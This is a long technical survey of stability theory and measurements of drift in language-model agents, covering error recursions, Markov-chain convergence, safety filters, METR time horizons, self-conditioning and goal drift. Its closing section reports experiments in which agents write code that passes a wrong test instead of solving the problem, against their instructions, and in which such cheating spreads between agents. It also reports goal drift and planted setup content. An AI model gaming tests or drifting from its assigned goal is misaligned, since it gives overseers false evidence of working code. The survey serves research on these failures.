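A coding agent's commands are exact, so rounding is not a problem, and the loss from imitating an expert can't exceed T²ε. How close it comes to that depends mainly on u, the cost of a single wrong action. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions and makes a mistake in one of 1,000 of the states it reaches. An expert could repair 99% of these mistakes in two extra steps, but the other 1%, such as deleting the only copy of a file, cost the equivalent of all 200 steps. The expected loss is

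200·0.001·(0.99·2 + 0.01·200) ≈ 0.8 steps

and the irreversible 1% of mistakes account for half of it. Keeping backups so that the expert could repair these mistakes in two steps as well would cut the expected loss to 0.4 steps, even if the agent made just as many mistakes.

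## Applying stability theory to language-model agents

The bounds on imitation compare an agent with an expert, but for a new task nobody knows what an expert would do at every step. Several recent papers therefore treat the agent as a dynamical system and try to bound its drift directly. Most of them reuse the earlier error recursion, with a measure of drift in place of the prediction error. The recursion is sound, but it is hard to show that its assumptions describe a real agent.

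### What the state contains

An agent's state, as defined earlier, is its context window plus any persistent memory, and its transition map includes the harness, the software around the model. Changing the harness therefore changes the map even if the model's weights stay the same. Zhang and colleagues' paper on agent harnesses gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro with one harness and 55.4% with another. A stability result for an agent would not carry over to the same model in a different harness.

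*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) uses a much larger state for agents that control machines. It includes the machine's physical condition, the agent's memory, the controller's adjustable parameters, the choice of controller, the workflow and the goal. If an agent is allowed to revise its goal, the goal can drift too.

Some of an agent's state is easy to miss. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) notes that a tool registered under some name can stay registered after a session ends. Two agents with identical conversations could then behave differently. Wang also planted content in the setup of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and checked whether it still affected responses at turn 10. Planted preferences and instructions still had an effect in all ten runs. The share of runs influenced by a planted persona fell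 from 90% to 10%, and the model corrected planted false facts.

Choosing a distance is even harder, because "delete the old backup" and "do not delete the old backup" are nearly the same text but have opposite effects. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* uses distances between embeddings and finds that the instruction determines how a loop behaves. When a model repeatedly paraphrased its own text, the text settled into a cluster, but no stable cluster formed when the same model repeatedly negated it. The paper calls the paraphrasing loop contractive, but this only means that a single run settles. Runs from different texts need not merge, and good paraphrasing should keep them apart. The paper also acknowledges that the conditions of classical stability theorems cannot be verified for such loops.

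### The argument, premise by premise

The usual argument for bounded drift has four premises:

1. A number D(t), which is never negative, measures everything about the agent's drift that matters.
2. Without disturbances, each step multiplies D by at most λ, for some λ below 1, from every state the agent can reach.
3. Disturbances add at most d to D at each step.
4. The same λ and d apply for the whole run.

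The earlier recursion limits long-run drift to d/(1 − λ), which is 1 when λ = 0.9 and d = 0.1. But suppose the context window fills up after 50 steps and λ rises to 1.02. Starting from D = 1, the bound then reaches 38 after another 100 steps, and a test that ended at step 50 would not have shown this growth.

### Context equilibria

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to conversations. It argues that drift settles at a "context equilibrium" instead of continuing to accumulate, and that reminders can lower this equilibrium. The paper's D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities of a test model and those of GPT-4.1, given the same conversation. It is the average of log(q/p) over tokens drawn from the test model, where q is the test model's probability for the token and p is GPT-4.1's. D is zero when the two models assign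 the same probabilities.

They describe its changes by

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

where g is the systematic change, η is noise of at most ε, and δ is the effect of a reminder. If D* is the equilibrium and δ̄ the average strength of the reminders, their bound is

|D(t) − D*| ≤ λ^t·|D(0) − D*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ)

The paper assumes that λ is below 1 and presents the bound as a way to interpret its data, not as a universal proof. The stated condition that g is monotone would not be enough to bound drift. With g(D) = 0.1·D, for example, drift grows by 10% per turn.

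The last term is also wrong. With λ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and δ̄ = 0.3, it equals −0.4, so the distance on the left would eventually have to be negative, which is impossible. In a linear model, a steady reminder of this strength lowers the equilibrium by 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, and noise can still move D up to 0.2 away from the new equilibrium.

Both experiments were short. In one, models had to rewrite a passage as three formal bullet points over eight turns while the user asked for an increasingly informal style. In the other, models played customers with fixed goals in τ-bench, a simulation of retail and airline service. Divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing. In τ-bench, reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised another model's ratings of the responses from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 on a five-point scale. Reminders are easy to add, so the result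 is useful whether or not an equilibrium exists.

The evidence for an equilibrium is much weaker. Dongre and colleagues fit the line

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t)

and treat a negative b as a restoring force. A deviation from the equilibrium is then multiplied by 1 + b at each turn:

| Model | Reminders | b | Factor 1 + b | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | −1.432 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
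| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | −2.444 | −1.44 | 17.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | no | −1.049 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | yes | −1.007 | −0.01 | 15.7 |

Rolling a die at every turn also gives b = −1. After a six, the next roll is 2.5 lower on average, and after a one it is 2.5 higher, although nothing pulls the die toward the middle. The larger model's results look like those of the die, since its divergence at one turn hardly predicts its divergence at the next. With reminders, the smaller model's factor is −1.44, so by the paper's theory deviations would switch sign and grow by 44% each turn. Reminders also raised the larger model's estimated equilibrium.

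These oddities are probably noise. The published rank correlations are consistent with each fit using only seven data points, one for each change in an eight-turn conversation. A slow trend can easily go unnoticed in so little data. A rise of 0.3 per turn would add about 2 over seven changes, which is half the typical scatter around the line fitted to the larger model's results without reminders. Over 200 turns, the same rise would add 60.

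Even in a longer experiment, D would measure only the new error at each step of the earlier recursion, not the accumulated distance from where the agent should be. This is because both models respond to the same conversation, including any mistakes already in it. Suppose that at every step an agent has a 1% chance of deleting an important file, while the reference model has a 0.01% chance, and that they otherwise behave identically. D stays at about 0.04, far below the averages of 5.8 to 6.9 measured in τ-bench without reminders. Yet the agent has an 87% chance of deleting the file within 200 steps, compared with 2% for the reference model.

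### Where the contraction comes from

Some papers simply assume contraction. AOI, a system of three agents that repairs cloud services, repeatedly summarizes its records with a language model. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AOI*, assume that summarization leaves one context unchanged, and that each summary brings any other context closer to it by a factor α below 1, apart from a small error. They then prove that the context ends up near the unchanged one, but this follows almost directly from the assumption.

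A good summarizer should not be contracting, because after enough rounds the records of two unrelated outages would become almost indistinguishable. Bai and colleagues report that AOI's summaries preserve 92.8% of diagnostic information, which suggests that its summarizer does not contract.

*Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (2026) assumes that the average error shrinks by a fraction γ per step and grows by at most ν, which gives a limit of ν/γ. The claim that some error must always remain needs a separate condition, which the paper proposes testing by regressing the next error on the current one. Testing the condition is better than assuming it, but researchers would have to compare the result with what pure noise produces, as the die example shows.

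Contraction can also come from a rule agents are supposed to follow. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), each agent combines its initial belief with a weighted average of the group's current beliefs, with a weight of at most λ < 1 on the average. Averaging cannot increase the largest difference between two sets of beliefs, and the weight reduces it, so the rule contracts. If no model output departs from the rule by more than δ, the beliefs stay within δ/(1 − λ) of those the rule would produce. With δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.8, that is 0.25. This is a sound use of the recursion, but δ is measured only over the run under study, and a longer run may contain a larger departure. The rule may also produce false beliefs.

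Eslami and Yu derive conditions for an agent that switches between controllers. Suppose that each controller makes a Lyapunov function V fall at a rate γ, that adjusting the controller's parameters reduces this rate by at most r, and that one switch can multiply V by at most ν. The system is stable if the average time between switches is more than

ln ν/(γ − r)

With γ = 0.5 per second and ν = 2, the agent must wait an average of 1.4 seconds between switches if r = 0, and 3.5 seconds if r = 0.3. An agent that always picks the controller that currently looks best can therefore destabilize a machine that either controller alone would keep stable. In a simulation with two state variables, the formula predicted a threshold of 1.3 seconds, and the observed threshold was about 1.2. But the simulation contained no language model, and Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants may be hard to bound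 for a language model.

Their most general theorem also covers memory and changing goals, but under it both converge to zero along with the physical state. An agent whose memory converged to zero would forget its task. The theorem's conditions also conflict unless the variables that describe the goal are zero. When they aren't zero, V must stay above some positive value, yet it must also decay toward zero while those variables are held fixed. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover agents whose goal variables aren't zero.

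Wang states a similar condition for agents with planted content but acknowledges that nobody can check it, because the full state and transition probabilities of a deployed system are unknown. If the condition held, stability would be the problem, because the agent would be drawn to the contaminated state, just as the thermostat kept returning to the wrong temperature.

### Convergence to a long-run distribution

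Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, tried to find a function that decreases as an agent works. Their agent repeatedly proposed formulas to fit a set of data. From about 50,000 recorded steps, they estimated a "potential" that is lower for states the agent tends to move toward. Among the more probable transitions, the potential fell in 70%, rose in 26% and stayed the same in the rest. It is therefore not a strict Lyapunov function, even on the data used to construct it. The formulas the agent preferred did not necessarily fit the data better.

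In a simpler test, models had to replace one word with another whose letters add up to 100, counting A as 1 and Z as 26. In 20,000 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 5 different valid words, while GPT-5 Nano produced 645. Some models thus settle quickly on a few answers and others keep exploring.

An agent that keeps moving at random can still converge in a weaker sense, if the probabilities of its states approach fixed values. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, prove this for a fixed model that generates text forever. Suppose the model can choose among T tokens and has a window of K tokens, and that it drops the oldest token when the window is full. Its state is then one of roughly T^K texts, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. This makes the model a finite Markov chain. Every token has a positive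 probability, so any full window can turn into any other within K steps. Let ε be the smallest of these K-step probabilities. After n tokens, the probability of any particular text differs from its long-run value by at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

where ⌊n/K⌋ is n/K rounded down. The long-run distribution is the same for every prompt. This is a kind of contraction, but of probabilities and not of texts. Two copies of the model may never write the same thing, but eventually nobody could tell from the text which prompt either copy had started with.

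The proof needs no assumption about drift, but the time it guarantees is too long to be useful. With T possible tokens and a window of K tokens, there are T^K possible windows. Their probabilities K steps after any starting window add up to 1, so the smallest, ε, is at most 1/T^K. For GPT-3, which has about 50,000 tokens and a window of 2,048, ε is at most about 10⁻⁹⁶²⁸. The bound then takes at least about 10⁹⁶³¹ tokens to halve. A computer producing a trillion tokens per second since the Big Bang would have produced about 4 × 10²⁹ tokens.

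Real convergence may be much faster than the bound. A model that picked every token uniformly at random would forget its prompt completely after K tokens, although the bound on its convergence is just as slow. But convergence can also be slow in a tiny model. Zekri and colleagues trained a model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a context window of three. At a sampling temperature of 2, where choices are very random, it converged after 30 steps. At a temperature of 1, it took 300 steps, and at 0.2 it had not converged after a million.

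Many sampling procedures exclude unlikely tokens, which makes some probabilities zero, and the proof then no longer applies. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives two conditions for a simpler type of language model: every context must be reachable from every other, and the chain must not cycle with a fixed period. An agent that gets stuck alternating between two commands violates both conditions.

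An agent can converge quickly to bad behavior. Suppose it abandons its task with a probability of 1% per step and returns to it with a probability of 0.01%. The influence of its starting state halves about every 68 steps, but in the long run it spends only about 1% of its time on the task. If the long-run distribution is the same for every initial prompt, the user's instructions eventually have no effect. A harness can prevent this by repeating the task in the prompt at every step, which gives each task its own Markov chain, though that chain's long-run distribution may still favor wrong results.

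Some narrow systems can reasonably be modeled as a fixed, finite chain. *On the Convergence of Large Language Model Optimizer for Black-Box Network Management* (2025) does this for a model that manages a communication network, where the state is the set of example actions in the prompt. Most agents also write files, which become part of the state. If a log grows at every step, the system never returns to an earlier state, so it has no long-run distribution over states. A real disk is finite, but a single gigabyte can hold about 10 to the power of 2.4 billion different contents. If a developer updates a tool or other people edit the same files, the transition probabilities change, and there may be no fixed distribution to approach.

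### Proofs that do not depend on the model

Stability theory is strongest when it can guarantee a result without proving anything about the language model. Suppose a model chooses the setting x(t) for the earlier room with T(t+1) = 0.5·T(t) + 0.5·x(t), and a simple program limits x to between 18 and 22 °C. The temperature approaches this range from any starting value and, once inside, stays there. This remains true if the model hallucinates, someone changes the prompt, or the developer replaces the model.

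Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey more general versions of this arrangement, in which the model acts as a slow supervisor that chooses targets, limits or controller settings, while a fast, verified controller runs the machine. They write the model's choice as the ideal setting plus an error. If the controller's command changes by at most L per unit of change in the setting, an error of size e changes the command by at most L·e. Input-to-state stability then turns this bound on the disturbance into a bound on the machine's state. Existing theory about control over unreliable networks can also handle slow answers as delays and failed calls as lost messages.

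Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because each application has to prove its own premises. They consider the widespread lack of stability proofs the field's central open problem. They also find that guarantees are strongest for models that only help design a controller, which engineers verify before use, and weakest for models that issue commands directly to the machine.

Over long runs, a limit on the model's error is more reliable if the designer enforces it than if the designer only estimates it. The template relies on large errors being improbable, but as with random disturbances, even an improbable error becomes likely over enough calls. The program that restricts x applies its limit to every call without exception. Restricting each choice may still not be enough if the model chooses controllers or their gains, because switching too often between acceptable choices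 can cause instability. In that case, the program must also limit how often they change.

Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, put a filter between GPT-4o and a small wheeled robot. In each planning cycle:

1. GPT-4o receives the robot's position, its distance from the goal and its sensor readings, and proposes the next three moves.
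2. When an obstacle is near, the filter computes zonotopes that contain every state the robot could reach under this plan.
3. If one of them overlaps an obstacle, the filter tries to adjust the plan by gradient descent.
4. If that fails, the robot follows its previous safe plan, which ends in a complete stop.

The proof is by induction. At the start, the robot can brake and stay safe indefinitely. If it has a safe plan that ends in a stop, in the next cycle it either gets another such plan or continues with the old one. It therefore never hits an obstacle, however long it runs. The proof does not depend on how GPT-4o chooses its moves, so drift in the model cannot invalidate it. In simulations with three and five obstacles, the robot had no collisions, and the filter's calculations took between 0.04 and 0.22 seconds.

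The proof does depend on the plant, which is the control engineer's term for the machine and its surroundings. The designer must know that:

- A small change in the robot's state or command changes its next state by at most a known factor.
- Disturbances stay within a known set.
- Recorded data cover the possible states and commands densely enough.
- The robot can brake to a stop within a known number of steps and then stay still.
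- Obstacles do not move during a run, and the sensors detect all of them immediately.

The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. Hafez and colleagues estimate the factor from recorded data. Apart from noise, the largest change in the recordings cannot exceed the true maximum, so the estimate tends to be too low and the computed sets too small. The last condition fails when a person walks in front of the robot.

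The guarantee also does not cover reaching the goal. Hafez and colleagues had to specify a minimum speed of 0.1 meters per second in the prompt to stop GPT-4o from outputting zero, and they found that different wording could make its planning fail.

For a coding agent, the closest thing to a well-understood plant is an isolated copy of the project. If the operating system blocks all writes outside this copy, the agent cannot damage other files over any number of steps, and saved snapshots can reverse its changes to the copy. A filter on the agent's commands can reject one that would touch a protected folder, but it cannot determine whether a patch fixes the bug. If the agent can also send emails or make payments, snapshots cannot undo their effects. A safety proof would then need a model of how outside services and their users respond, and nobody has such a model with a known error bound.

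## What has been measured in long agent episodes

Nobody can write down the transition map of a typical language-model agent, but researchers can run the agent and record what happens. Most record only whether it finished its task, which doesn't show whether an early disturbance fades, persists or grows. Testing that requires changing one thing early in a run, keeping everything else the same and comparing what follows with an unchanged run. Only a few studies of language-model agents do this.

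### How success falls with task length

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to complete the task. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs each model six times on each task. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so a model with a 16-hour horizon has not necessarily run for 16 hours.

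GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its 228 tasks included too few long ones. It published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every 7 months.

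The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler accounted for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in the suite it introduced in January, and estimated the rest. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on these long tasks to be illegitimate.

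Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise steadily with the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data for 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. A model therefore needs to improve much less to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Horizons can also be far shorter in real work. According to Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, horizons extrapolated from METR's data at an 80% success rate are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

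### The constant-failure-rate model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple model fits METR's earlier data well. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail during each minute that a human would need for the task. If h is the 50% horizon, then

probability of success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a half-life of 8 hours succeeds at 50% of 8-hour tasks, 25% of 16-hour tasks and 12.5% of 24-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about a third of its half-life, or 2.6 hours, and its 99% horizon is 7 minutes. Ord reasons that a task consists of many steps, each of which could end the attempt.

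The model can still hold when agents notice and repair their errors. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps and repairs 90% of these errors before they cause harm. It then fails at a constant rate of 0.1% per step, and its half-life rises from 69 steps to 693. The model is wrong only if the failure rate changes during a run. The rate might fall as the agent becomes familiar with a codebase, or rise as its context window fills up.

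Later analyses seemed to show that it falls. They used the Weibull curve, which adds one parameter:

probability of success = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Estimates of κ were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

However, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that these curves cannot support the conclusion, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In the last column of this table, half of the tasks have a half-life of 4 hours and the other half 19.3 hours:

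| Task length | Constant rate, h = 8 hours | Falling rate, κ = 0.7 | Two kinds of task, each with a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 85% | 90% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 12.5% | 22% | 22% |
| 40 hours | 3% | 12% | 12% |

The last two columns agree for long tasks, although no single task in the last column has a falling failure rate. Nearly all the successes at 24 and 40 hours come from the easier kind of task. Zhao proves more generally that falling, constant and rising failure rates can all produce the type of curve that METR fits, given a suitable mix of easy and hard tasks, as long as the curve is not too steep.

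In METR's data, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on every task, six runs of the same task would all succeed only 1.6% of the time.

Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether the failure rate changes during a run. If the rate is constant, two runs of an 8-hour task involve as much risk as one run of a 16-hour task of the same difficulty. The horizon at which four runs all succeed should then be a quarter of the single-run horizon. An analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites found that the four-run horizon was shorter by a factor of only about 2.4. In the Weibull model, this implies a κ of about 1.6 within each task, so the failure rate would rise by about half each time the elapsed time doubles.

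But this calculation assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption with two open reasoning models on a synthetic task in which every step can be checked. Each model received the same problem in two versions, one with twice as many steps as the other. In all four experiments, the model was less accurate on the shared steps in the longer version. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt, although for one model these added only 144 tokens. Long tasks can thus be harder from the beginning, which looks like a rising failure rate in data that contain only final results.

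The constant-rate model is therefore still a reasonable rough guide to how often an agent succeeds, although it probably underestimates success on tasks much longer than the horizon. It is not evidence about what happens inside a run, because a final score doesn't record disturbances that faded, such as errors the agent repaired.

### Whether mistakes lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tracked errors turn by turn in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running sum. This requires no planning, and all but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right. Yet even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. At a constant accuracy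 of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake.

An error in the sum persists because later turns only add numbers to the sum, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the earlier error recursion. To count new mistakes separately, Sinha and colleagues checked at each turn whether the model had added the right number to its previous sum, even if that sum was wrong. This per-turn accuracy also fell during the run, so new mistakes became more frequent.

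There were two possible causes, the length of the conversation and the mistakes in it. Sinha and colleagues separated them by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. They then measured accuracy at turn 100:

- With a fully correct history, smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect.
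- As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy fell, even in the largest models.

The paper calls the second effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes may be another mistake. Because the experimenters chose the errors themselves, the result is good evidence that the errors caused the drop.

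The result does not show whether the error rate levels off or keeps growing. Suppose the chance of a new mistake is ε + c·f, where f is the share of earlier answers that were wrong. If c is below 1, f settles at ε/(1 − c). With ε = 2%, that is 4% for c = 0.5 and 20% for c = 0.9. If c is 1 or more, f keeps growing until the formula no longer applies. Even when f settles, the effect of an early series of mistakes fades slowly, because the old answers stay in the history. With c = 0.5, the run has to become 100 times as long for this effect to shrink tenfold.

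Deleting the earlier turns sets f to zero, and Sinha and colleagues found that this reduces self-conditioning. It can't correct an error in the running sum, though, because the model needs that sum to continue. Asking models to check their own answers helped only partly.

Reasoning before each answer worked much better. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models aim for correct answers instead of likely continuations, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns may help.

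Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. Without it, even the largest models could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and GPT-5 could add 2,176, each with at least 80% accuracy.

The strong self-conditioning in the 2025 models that did not reason before answering is probably a poor guide to the leading models, which now do. But the evidence that reasoning removes self-conditioning comes from one model family and an easy task. The model only has to add a number to a running sum, so it can ignore how it reached that sum. A coding agent has to build on its own earlier files, including the faulty ones. Zhao's results also show that reasoning does not remove every effect of length.

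### Goal drift

An agent can carry out every step competently and still stop pursuing its assigned goal. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in the system prompt and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns in the context as it got longer, which resembles self-conditioning. In some runs, the agents first had to pursue a temporary instrumental goal for a set number of steps. Arike and colleagues then scored how well the agents returned to the goal in the system prompt, and counted failure to undo earlier choices as drift too. This design can test whether the effect of a disturbance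 fades once the disturbance ends.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) changes the agent's starting state instead. Newer models mostly kept to their goals when they began the task themselves. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the wrong direction, even though their instructions still contained the original goal. In these cases, the difference between a clean and a drifted history persisted. The earlier finding about drift during an agent's own run therefore largely no longer applies to newer models, but a bad starting state remains a problem. This matters in practice because agents often continue from other agents' records.

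Much longer runs are harder to interpret. In Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine, capable models from early 2025 could fail catastrophically in runs of more than 20 million tokens. Such a failure shows that something grew or persisted, but the disturbance that caused it is hard to identify without a matching undisturbed run. The eight-turn conversations behind the idea of a context equilibrium, by contrast, are too short to rule out slow growth.

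### Repeated rewriting

Agents often rewrite their own notes, summaries and plans. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a simple version of this loop. Commercial and open models paraphrased human-written texts, then paraphrased the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The wording settled into short cycles in which the same few versions kept returning, even though a huge number of paraphrases were possible.

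A deterministic loop over texts of limited length must eventually return to an earlier text and then repeat forever, because a given text always leads to the same next text. But the cycles began surprisingly soon and were hard to prevent. Changing the sampling settings, or alternating between prompts or between models, disrupted them only slightly. Other tasks that allow a model to reconstruct the earlier input from its output, such as translating a text back and forth between two languages, behaved similarly.

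These changes are disturbances, and their effect on the wording mostly faded, but this doesn't show that errors in content fade too. If a model turns "at least 10" into "about 10" in the third round, faithful paraphrases in later rounds will preserve the mistake. To test whether content is stable, an experimenter would have to introduce a factual change and check whether it persists in later rounds.

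The loop also receives no new information. An agent that updates its notes after every action gets new input each time, which could break a cycle or add new errors.

### Cheating that carries over and spreads

When several agents share a record of their work, one agent's mistake becomes another's input. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents could stay honest by handing in a correct program and accepting the failed test, or by pointing out that the test itself was wrong.

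Most of the agents used the model gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat still cheated.

To test whether the effect lasts, Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. The table shows how many cheated on it:

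| Who solved the second problem | First agent had seen an accepted cheat | First agent had seen an empty record |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent, in the same conversation | 70% | 32% |
| A new agent with only the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% |

The disturbance clearly persisted into a new task within the same conversation, but starting a new conversation removed most of it. With 168 agents per group, the remaining difference of 7 percentage points could easily be chance. A context reset therefore seems to work here, unlike with the running sum, because the notes don't have to contain the cheat. The experiments stopped after the second problem, so they do not show whether the effect would have faded over later problems.

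The high rate of 32% after an empty record may be due to a small difference in the instructions. In another experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when one sentence told them that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 in teams without that sentence. Such a difference can affect cheating about as much as a teammate's example.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, that share reached only 12%.

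This looks like a disturbance that grows, but the design cannot fully establish that, because the planted agent kept cheating and so renewed the disturbance in every round. The planted cheat also cannot by itself explain the first 11%, since only six agents could see it at that point, at most 3% of the 191 agents that were not planted. Some of the others may have cheated because they saw honest code fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty. Four rounds are also too few to show where the spread would stop.

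Whether cheating spreads depends on the task and the model. Networks working on a different problem also had a planted cheater, but none of the 3,055 submissions contained a cheat. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold in other settings, since another 2026 study that Vaid cites found that the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.
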